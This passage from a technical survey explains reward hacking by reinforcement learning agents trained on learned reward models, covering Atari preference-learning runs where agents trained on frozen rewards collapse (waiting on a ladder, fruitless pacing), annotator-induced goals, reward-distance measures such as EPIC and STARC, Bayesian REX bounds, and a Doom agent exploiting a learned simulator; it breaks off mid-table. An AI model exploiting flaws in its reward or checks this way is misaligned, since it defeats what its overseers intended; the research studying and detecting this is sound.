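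The earlier project had also used six of the nine games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. Training lasted 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, a total of 50 million steps or about 39 days of play at normal speed. The reward model stayed fixed within each round. At the end of a round, the system drew 25-step clips at random from the latest play, an annotator compared them, and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far.

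The full schedule had 6,800 labels, including 500 collected before the main training. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most experiments used the oracle and ran three times. In some experiments, the system also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's initial play with clips of the expert's play and marking the expert's as better.

At one point, the black rectangle that hid the score covered a slightly different area in the demonstrations than in the agent's own frames. In the games that relied most on demonstrations, this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero.

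The table gives average scores for the expert, for agents trained with the full schedule and automatic labels, and for agents trained with the same algorithm but on the true score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
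| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than agents trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other games, although the test was uneven because the true score gave feedback on every step. About 1,000 human comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The largest shortfall was in Seaquest, where the agents never learned to surface for air.

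### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then tested the reward models themselves. For each game, they took the reward model from the best run, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Learning should have been easier for the new agent, because its reward model had been trained on all of the run's labels, while the original agent had started with one trained on a few hundred.

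The new agent, trained with a frozen reward model, did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labelling in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose dramatically over training while its real score fell. The published curves show only one run for each of these three games, so we can't tell from them how often a collapse occurs or how much its timing varies. The other six games had no comparable failure, so freezing a reward model does not always cause one.

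A reward model can evidently produce a good agent and still be unsafe for training another. One possible reason is that the original agent's reward model changed after every round, so that agent might have had only a few rounds to exploit a particular flaw, while the new agent had all 500. Another is that the new agent learned in a different order and reached situations the original never visited. Training the original agent further on its own frozen reward model would help to separate these explanations.

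Later work with simulated robots and cars also had mixed results. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 clips from 20 stages in the training of expert agents, to cover a wide range of skill. They labelled the clips synthetically in six ways and trained new agents on the resulting frozen reward models. In three of ten environments, some of these agents matched the experts. In others, such as a swimming robot and a four-legged one, they did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward, although the reward models' errors on held-out data had fallen steadily during training.

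### How the loopholes arose

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how agents trained on these learned rewards behaved in two games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped towards the suspect but missed.

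Ibarz and colleagues attribute such loopholes partly to reward models that give reward at the wrong steps. A label applies to a whole clip, so it does not show which of the 25 steps earned the points. Suppose a player climbs for ten steps and then takes a key worth 1 point. One reward model gives 1 point for the key, and another gives 0.1 for each step of the climb. Any clip that contains both the climb and the key totals 1 under either model, so only a clip that cuts the sequence short can distinguish them.

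The two models also agree over long stretches of ordinary play, because a normal player who climbs the ladder goes on to take the key. Ibarz and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the learned reward matched the score better when they summed both over 1,000 steps than over 25.

The difference matters when an agent stops on the ladder. Both projects used a discount factor of 0.99. If the second reward model also gives 0.1 for every step spent on the top rung, waiting there forever has a discounted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while climbing and taking the key returns just under 1. Waiting is therefore the better choice under the learned reward, even though the model predicts the labels well.

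*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes the agent's behaviour on the ladder to a confusion between reward and value, the reward an agent can expect from a state onwards. The top rung has a high value because the key is close, but the learned reward model gives the agent reward just for being there. Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem because an agent gains nothing from it by standing still. The paper treats the missed jumps in Private Eye as a separate fault, where the reward model rewards the agent for almost catching the suspect.

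Comparisons also carry little information about the size of a reward, and the allowance for random answers reduces it further. If the better clip's total is 5 points higher, the model predicts the right answer with a probability of 0.944, for a loss of about 0.058. If it is 50 points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss 0.051. The labels therefore hardly favour a 50-point difference over a 5-point one, so the model can give a minor event nearly as much reward as a major one. In Seaquest the reward model failed to learn how much more the player gets for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

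Sparse rewards make both problems worse, because most pairs of clips contain no points. If one clip in 50 contains a reward, about 4 percent of random pairs include such a clip. Of 6,800 labels, around 270 would then give the model information about where the points come from, and the rest would be ties. A tie is evidence that the two clips deserve equal reward, but the model can't learn from ties alone what a reward looks like.

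A large share of the comparisons in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge were ties. Automatic labels, which always prefer the expert's clip to the agent's, helped in these games and in Hero because they never produce ties. In Private Eye, an agent trained with comparisons but no automatic labels did worse than one trained by imitation alone. But automatic labels are only reliable if the expert always plays better than the agent, which was not the case in Breakout. The best strategy in that game is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, and preferring the expert's clips lowered the agent's score.

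All of these mechanisms can occur without annotator mistakes. The frozen reward models seem to have been trained on the oracle's labels, because Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels. The collapses in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye therefore probably happened with reward models trained on labels that matched the score exactly.

### When annotators teach a different goal

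Human labels added a separate problem, which appeared when Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned reward against the real score. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the reward from models trained on human labels did not follow the score. These models may have learned exactly what the annotators meant to teach, because the annotators had valued hitting the ball above scoring and had punished deaths.

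The instructions given to contractors may be partly to blame. The 2017 guide said that a clip showing the player's death was definitely bad, and its advice for Breakout listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. It also told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there. The contractors in 2018 received similar instructions to judge only visible outcomes. If they also had the rest of the guide, their preferences followed it closely.

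The restriction to single clips could also explain why agents sometimes learned to miss the ball. A miss and the easy hit after the restart can fall into different clips. An annotator can correctly mark down the miss and approve of the hit, but if the reward for the hit exceeds the penalty for the miss, the agent can learn the whole sequence without anyone having approved of it.

Annotators also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues say that this created "reward pits", places where the agent repeated a fruitless behaviour because it kept earning reward. The mechanism resembles the one on the ladder, except that here the annotators caused it.

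This kind of guidance can also help. It made human labels more effective than the true score in Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues think it explains why human labels beat the oracle's in BeamRider. It may help in Enduro because a driver who keeps gaining on other cars will soon overtake them, so the guidance and the score reward the same behaviour. In a maze, by contrast, an agent can keep earning reward by heading in a promising direction, turning round and doing it again.

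Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates and found that random mistakes did serious damage mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. Sparse rewards are a likely explanation. At the annotators' error rate of 5 to 10 percent, 340 to 680 of 6,800 labels would be wrong. If annotators make mistakes on ties as often as on other pairs, the false preferences could outnumber the 270 or so informative labels in the example above. The training method may also have allowed for too few errors. It assumes that 10 percent of answers are random, and half of those would be right by chance, so it allows for an error rate of only 5 percent.

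### How much online labelling prevents

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They concluded that online labelling effectively prevents it in Atari. Annotators can mark an exploit down once it makes up a significant part of the agent's play.

The correction works even if the oracle can only declare a tie. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to a clip of the agent waiting on the ladder and 0 to a clip of it walking about. Neither clip scores in the game, so the oracle declares a tie. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the loss is 1.55, while equal totals would reduce it to 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two totals together, which it may do by lowering the reward for waiting on the ladder or by raising the reward for walking about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes a similar ambiguity whenever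 a reward ranks a pair wrongly.

This correction requires a mixed pair, in which one clip shows the exploit and the other shows something else. If the agent spends half its time on the ladder, half of all random pairs are mixed. If it spends 95 percent of its time there, fewer than 10 percent are mixed, and in most of the others both clips show the ladder. The full schedule supplied about 50 labels per round at the start of training and about 5 at the end. An exploit that filled 95 percent of the agent's play late in training would therefore appear in a mixed pair about once every two rounds, or 200,000 steps.

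In some of the 2018 runs that used online labelling, the game score dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Later labels reversed these Goodhart drops, but anyone who had stopped training during one would have kept a bad agent. If there had been no game score to check, the rising learned reward would have made training appear successful. Online labelling therefore corrects reward hacking after it has begun, and the harm done in the meantime depends on how quickly the labels arrive.

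More labels did not reliably raise the agent's true score. Without demonstrations, when the number of labels doubled from 3,400 to 6,800, the average score fell from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider and from 7,800 to 5,800 in Q*bert. Each setting had three runs, so these drops could be due to chance.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as reward hacking. The agents that missed the ball on purpose in Pong and Breakout, and the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge, had online labels throughout. Their behaviour raised the learned reward but lowered the score, and new labels did not correct it because they came from annotators with the same priorities. Ibarz and colleagues classify these cases as a mismatch between two reward functions. Online labelling can correct errors that the annotator would recognise in a short clip, but it reinforces the annotator's misunderstandings. The same problem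 occurred with the oracle in Seaquest, which gave only a small penalty for the end of a game, so the agent kept learning to stay underwater.

With those limits, the evidence for online labelling is fairly strong. The frozen reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye came from successful runs and had been trained on every label from them, yet agents trained on these models did far worse than agents whose reward models were still being updated. Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, fitting and optimising several times, using a larger reward model in place of the true judge. Overoptimisation decreased from one cycle to the next as the learned rewards came closer to the larger model's. The improvement began to level off after three cycles, and some overoptimisation always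 remained.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

In 2017, labelling the comparisons for one Atari run took about five hours. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of this labour at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. The full labelling schedule used in 2018 took about nine hours, at 750 labels per hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

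The total amount of labelling is modest, but it has to be spread over the whole run. In the human experiments, annotators labelled clips about every six hours, after roughly 12 rounds of training. At that pace, 500 rounds take more than ten days and about 40 labelling sessions, which would shrink from around 45 minutes each at the start to 5 minutes at the end. Between sessions the agent played 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of game time, without any new human judgement, so an exploit that appeared just after a session could become more common throughout that period.

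*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) trains the reward model partly on labels from an oracle and partly on labels from a model that compares images of the agent with a written description of the task. The oracle's labels are also used to improve the image model, so that it can do more of the labelling.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) replaces human annotators with AI models that process both images and text. Because these models also make mistakes, it discusses a loss function that is less sensitive to noisy labels. Automatic labelling would allow much more frequent correction than one session every six hours. But a model that consistently misjudges a situation will repeat the error no matter how often it is queried, just as the annotators in Pong did.

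Another way to save human time is to collect feedback for a few minutes and then let the agent continue training without the person. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, tested this with feedback from 50 people on Bowling, a treasure hunt and one-on-one hide and seek. Each person watched an agent learn and rated it continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 in the other games. The agents then trained for another 15 or 50 minutes with a reward model in place of the person.

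The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. Ji and Chen think people's standards rise during training, so they praise wandering around at first and criticise it later. A reward model fitted to the raw ratings has to reconcile these contradictions. Ji and Chen instead turned the ratings into comparisons. They compared only moments within the same five seconds, when the person's standard had probably not changed, and counted a pair as a tie if the ratings differed by less than 5 percent of the scale.

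With ratings from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way beat agents trained on the raw ratings in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than the agents trained on raw ratings in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had all 50 reward models vote on each pair and trained agents on the combined votes. This gave the best results overall, and in the treasure hunt and hide and seek it also outperformed training on a detailed reward written by experts.

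Frozen reward models were therefore useful in these games, but Ji and Chen tested them under easier conditions than Ibarz and colleagues did. Ji and Chen added the human feedback to the game's own sparse reward, so the learned reward never had to replace the score completely. Their agents also had less than an hour to find exploitable flaws in the learned reward.

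## Checking a learned reward apart from the agent it trained

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, new agents trained on frozen reward models did far worse than the agents that had trained alongside those models. The most direct way to test a reward model is to freeze it and train a new agent on it.

### Training new agents on a finished reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues did this with synthetic labels in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the "sampler", because its play supplies the clips, and they call the new agent the "relearner".

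One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot gains reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. Each reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. The sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, the researchers trained ten reward models, then five relearners on each model.

Relearners did worse when the samplers had practised for longer, even though the samplers themselves improved. The published curves show average returns, so they don't give a failure rate. With 8 million steps of practice, most of the labelled clips came from good running. A relearner starts out moving at random, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model had seen too few examples between poor and good running to guide the relearner. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the range of skill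 more evenly. However, Ibarz and colleagues kept every label from the start of training and still had three collapses, so early clips are not a complete remedy.

Another task was a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers rarely left that room, so the labels hardly constrained the learned reward outside it. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. They did worse because the networks had given high rewards to outside squares on which they had little data. Poor training can't explain the low returns, because the researchers calculated each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward.

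When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Separate networks tend to overrate different squares. If their errors were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The samplers did about equally well with one network or five, so their scores didn't show the difference between the two rewards.

Training a new agent against the frozen reward model would catch the kind of failure that Ibarz and colleagues found this way. But it takes a full training run, and someone has to score or watch the new agent. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the result can mislead. The new agent may do badly on a good reward because the learning algorithm failed, or it may do well despite a bad reward. For example, suppose the user prefers outcome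 A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks them A, C, B. The new agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

### Examining what the reward responds to

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied the reward network itself. They trained it directly to predict the true reward on an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from people's comparisons.

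In one of the researchers' grid worlds, a goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 point for covering it. The reward model receives images of the grid before and after each move. The researchers made saliency maps, which show how strongly the model's output depends on each pixel. The model relied mainly on the image after the move, although the correct rule requires the earlier image to locate the goal. They guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. This shortcut works in normal play because the agent hides the goal by covering it.

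The researchers confirmed the guess by altering images. When they deleted the goal, the model's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0, although the agent had just covered the first one. With many extra goals, the output was negative.

This wrong reward still produced a good policy. In a version of the game with goals in both corners, the learned reward was about 0 for covering a goal and slightly lower for anything else, so covering a goal was still the best choice. Agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. Michaud and colleagues also describe a change to the game that would be disastrous. If it included an object that removes every goal when the agent reaches it, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object.

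Blurring one part of the Atari screen at a time showed how much each part affected the predicted reward. In Seaquest the most influential part was the score display, which changes on the same step as the reward, so the model could predict points from a change in the digits. In Breakout the display changes one step too late to help, and the model relied on the ball.

Removing the display made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent could still learn from it. That agent scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward without the display. With the display present, the scores were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did better relative to the true one when the display was removed.

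Saliency maps and altered scenes can show what a reward depends on, but not whether an agent will exploit it. A saliency map of the frozen reward model in Montezuma's Revenge might have highlighted the player and the ladder, but a good reward model could depend on them too. Testing the model on a series of frames with the player motionless on the top rung would probably have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to suspect that loophole first.

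### Measuring the distance to the true reward

In a game, researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one directly, but subtracting one from the other is not enough. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping. The measure proposed by Gleave and colleagues, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores both changes. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

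C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here s′ is the state after the move, and m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action and a random next state. M is the average of m over random states. If shaping adds a constant to every move out of s, it also adds that constant to m(s), and the two cancel. The distance is then

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, called the coverage distribution. D is 0 when the forms agree perfectly and 1 when they are opposites.

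Suppose a player is on either a plain square or a flag square, and can stay or move to the other. The true reward is 1 whenever the player ends a move on the flag. A shaped version adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 4 on the flag and 0 on the plain square. A faulty version pays only for stepping onto the flag, much like the arrow tiles in the boat race. With γ = 0.5 and random choices that make all four moves equally likely, the rewards and their standard forms are:

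| Move | True | Shaped | Faulty | True, standard | Shaped, standard | Faulty, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain to plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Plain to flag | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Flag to plain | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Flag to flag | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The shaped reward looks very different from the true one, but both have the same standard form, so D = 0. For the faulty reward, ρ is about 0.45 and D is about 0.53. An agent trained on the faulty reward would keep stepping off the flag and back on, so only half of its moves would end on the flag.

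Now suppose the coverage distribution includes only moves from the plain square, perhaps because the recorded games stopped when the player reached the flag. The true and faulty rewards agree on both moves. If m and M stay the same, ρ is 1 and the distance falls to 0, even though the faulty reward would still train the same bad agent.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a simulated maze, where the agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They also tested a reward learned from comparisons and one learned with AIRL, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations while training an agent. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using moves from random play, expert play or a mixture of the two. The last column shows the true return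 of new agents trained on each reward. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −5.2.

| Reward | Random play | Expert play | Mixture | New agents' true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The AIRL result closely resembles the Atari failures. The agent trained alongside the reward got a return of −5.4, while new agents did about five times worse. EPIC gave a large distance under all three kinds of coverage, so it would have provided a warning before anyone trained a new agent. EPIC failed with Mirage unless the coverage mixed random and expert play. On either kind of play alone, EPIC placed Mirage closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons, even though the reward learned from comparisons trained good agents.

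The theory behind EPIC also depends on coverage. Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. Like C in the trapdoor example, K is large if the best policy for either reward makes some move much more often than the coverage distribution does, and no finite K works if the coverage omits that move. Even with good coverage the bound is loose. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in both Atari projects, 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600, while a player who earned 1 point on every step would have a return of only 100.

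A measured distance can also rise without harming new agents. McKinney and colleagues found that, in a 10-by-10 grid, the distance began to grow after the sampler had trained for 400,000 steps, but relearners did no worse.

EPIC's standard form has a further problem with learned rewards because it averages over random pairs of states, including jumps that are impossible in the game. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that this evaluates the reward model outside its training data, where its outputs may be inaccurate. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses moves closer to those possible in the environment.

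Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further by building the environment's rules into the standard form. One version is

C(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where the average covers the next states that the action can actually produce, and V is the expected return under some fixed policy, such as random play. The rewards are then rescaled to the same size before their distance is measured. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

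STARC distances also give an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC guarantees neither bound. It can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically, and its own upper bound depends on the size of the rewards, which may be large even when the player's choices hardly affect the return. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version that measured size and distance in the same way.

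Those guarantees apply to exact calculations with a finite number of states and actions. In larger environments researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, which can miss a rare exploit. The estimates can also be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when the correct value was 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 might have rejected a good reward.

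Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that calculating V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy. They designed SRRD, a measure that needs less computation, for data that includes only a small share of possible moves. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 of them. Their tests included Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft II. SRRD was better than earlier measures at recognising when rewards had been inferred from the same agent's behaviour, which is a different task from predicting whether a new agent will exploit a reward.

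For the frozen Atari models, a distance calculated from the original agent's play could have been reassuringly small. The best data for calculating it would have included the new agent's exploit, but finding that exploit required training the new agent.

### Checking rewards against rankings

EPIC and STARC require the true reward, so they are least useful when it is unavailable, which is when learned rewards are most needed. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which needs only a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories (recordings of play). If there are no ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs that the reward ranks in the same order as the person minus the share it ranks in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

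Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Each adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

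*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers the coefficient to retraining, partly because it covers the ranking of all trajectories, not just the highest-ranked ones. This breadth helps in judging general agreement but makes exploits harder to find, because a strong agent seeks out the trajectories that its reward ranks highest. If a reward misorders only the one pair in 500 that contains an exploit, its coefficient is still 0.996.

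*FOUNDER* (2025) tests learned rewards on behaviour saved while agents were learning their tasks, which is closer to the conditions an agent creates. It also argues that mistaking bad behaviour for good does far more harm than missing some good behaviour. An agent that receives too little reward for one good strategy may find another, but it will repeat a bad strategy that gets a high reward.

Newer benchmarks test reward models for agents that browse websites or use software tools. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) tests them on individual steps. Across five models, accuracy on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.981 with success on 100 web tasks, in which the reward model guided a search over possible actions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tests them on comparisons of whole trajectories and found that no evaluator was best in every category.

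A high benchmark score may be less informative about reinforcement learning than about best-of-n selection. For language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy was a good guide to best-of-n performance but not sufficient for successful training. This is probably because best-of-n chooses among answers from an unchanged model, while training can change the model until its answers differ greatly from those in the benchmark.

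### Bounding a policy's return under many possible rewards

A single reward model gives one prediction for unfamiliar behaviour, even if other rewards would fit the same labels. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) proposed Bayesian REX, which keeps a large sample of plausible rewards instead.

For each Atari game, the algorithm started from 12 recordings of mediocre play, ranked by score, which form 66 pairs. A neural network learned to summarise the screen as 64 numbers, and each candidate reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. The algorithm then drew 200,000 sets of weights from the posterior distribution, which assigns higher probability to sets that better explain the rankings under the Bradley-Terry model.

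To evaluate a policy without using the game's score, the researchers ran it for 100 episodes and averaged the episode totals for each of the 64 numbers. Multiplying these averages by each set of weights gave 200,000 possible returns. They took the 5th percentile as a lower bound, which the true return should exceed with 95 percent probability if the model's assumptions hold.

The researchers noticed that agents with higher true scores tended to play longer games. A learned reward that added a little for every step could therefore look accurate while giving a high total to any policy that survived, so they tested a policy that does nothing. In BeamRider, it survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game. The table compares the do-nothing policy with the best of four partly trained agents in each game and, for Breakout, with an agent trained on the most probable learned reward.

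| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| BeamRider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest, partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

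In BeamRider, an agent that did nothing earned only about a nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as the partly trained agent, but its games lasted 34 times as long, so its mean predicted total was higher. The problem showed up in the lower bound on that total, because some plausible reward functions gave a small penalty at each step, and these penalties added up over nearly 100,000 steps.

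The same test failed in Seaquest, where even the lower bound was far higher for doing nothing than for the agents that played. In Breakout, the bound gave a false alarm about the best policy. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because none of the recordings scored above 32, so they did not rule out that hitting the higher bricks was bad.

A few more labels corrected these errors. In Seaquest, the idle policy's lower bound fell from 842.5 to −578.2 after the researchers added one ranked recording of it. In Breakout, adding one recording each of the idle policy and the good agent lowered the idle policy's bound to −13.5 and raised the good agent's to 289.1. Online labelling works similarly, but here the researchers already knew which behaviour to show.

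Other ways of estimating uncertainty failed in different ways. An ensemble of five separately trained reward networks rejected the idle policy in Seaquest, but it also rated the weakest partly trained agent above the three better ones. Dropout, which varies one network's predictions by randomly disabling parts of it, gave the idle policy very high lower bounds in both Seaquest and Breakout.

A person can guess that doing nothing might be an exploit, but the agents in the frozen-model runs found their exploits by optimisation. One smaller test included policies that had been optimised in this way. Over the first 2,000 steps of BeamRider, an agent trained on Bayesian REX's own reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and scored 649, while an agent trained on the true score had a lower bound of only 19.5 but scored 2,135. A third agent had learned from an earlier version of the reward to dodge back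 and forth between the enemies' lines of fire. It scored 2.2, and its lower bound of 10.2 correctly ranked it last.

The bound therefore caught an extreme exploit but overrated the policy that had trained on the reward being tested. If it had been used on the frozen models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it might have given a warning during training, without access to the score. It would probably have missed the exploit if the 64 numbers summarising the screen left out whatever distinguished the exploit from good play, because every candidate reward uses those same numbers.

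## A Doom agent trained inside a learned simulator

The Atari agents played real games, and only their reward came from a neural network. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the whole game with neural networks. Their agent trained in a simulator that had learned from recordings how one level of the shooter Doom looks and behaves. The agent then had to play the real level.

In the level, Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The true return is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 consecutive games. The proxy reward is the number of steps survived in the simulator, which also predicts when the player dies.

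### Building the simulator

Training began with 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. Random players survive about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained roughly 2 million frames.

An image compressor with 4.4 million parameters then learned to encode each frame as 64 numbers and redraw the frame from them. It was trained to reproduce the picture, regardless of what mattered for survival. It captured the brick pattern on the side walls in detail but sometimes got the number of monsters wrong.

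The next part was a recurrent network with 1.7 million parameters, which carries a memory of 1,024 numbers from one step to the next. It learned to use this memory, the current code and the player's action to predict the next code and the probability that the player dies. Some events in the game are random, such as whether a monster fires, so the network predicts a weighted mixture of five bell curves for each number in the code, rather than a single value. To run the simulator, a program draws the next code from these curves, feeds it back into the network with the agent's next action, and repeats.

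*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a conference version of the work, reports that the simulator ends the game when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50 percent. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than deciding each death by a random draw. However, it also means that a step with a predicted 40 percent risk of death is safe in the simulator. A player who really faced that risk ten times in a row would have a 0.6 percent chance of surviving.

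The policy was a much smaller network called the controller. It had 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers in the code and the 1,024 numbers in the memory, and the weighted sum determined whether the player moved left, moved right or stayed put. An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES tuned the weights. In each generation it tested 64 versions of the controller in 16 simulated games each, then concentrated the next generation around the versions that had survived longest. The controller never trained in the real game.

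### Fireballs that never appeared

In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot in some games. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game, where the player has to dodge the fireballs.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such exploits are easy to find. One is distribution shift. The network learned only from recordings of random players, who typically died after a tenth of the maximum time, so a simulated game of 2,000 steps was far longer than almost any in its training data.

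The other reason is that the controller could read the recurrent network's memory. In the simulator, that memory largely determines what the monsters do next, so the controller had something like access to the game engine's internal variables, whereas a person playing Doom sees only the screen. The controller could search for movements that put the memory into a state where no fireballs followed.

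Cutting off this access would also have deprived the controller of the memory's useful predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained another controller on a car-racing game, using the real game instead of a learned simulator. It scored 632 on average when it could read only the image code and 906 when it could also read the memory.

### Turning up the randomness

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator less predictable by raising the temperature, τ, which controls how random the draws from the bell curves are. The method, taken from an earlier network that drew sketches, raises each curve's weight to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies each curve's standard deviation by √τ.

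Suppose one curve, with a weight of 0.1, represents a monster firing, and another, with a weight of 0.9, represents it not firing. At a temperature of 1, the monster fires in 10 percent of draws. At 1.3 it fires in about 16 percent, and at 0.1 it fires about once in 3.5 billion draws. A low temperature therefore almost eliminates the less likely events, which in Take Cover include the ones that kill the player.

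The table shows the average number of steps survived by agents trained at five temperatures. The ± figures are standard deviations across games, and each real score is an average over 100 games.

| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
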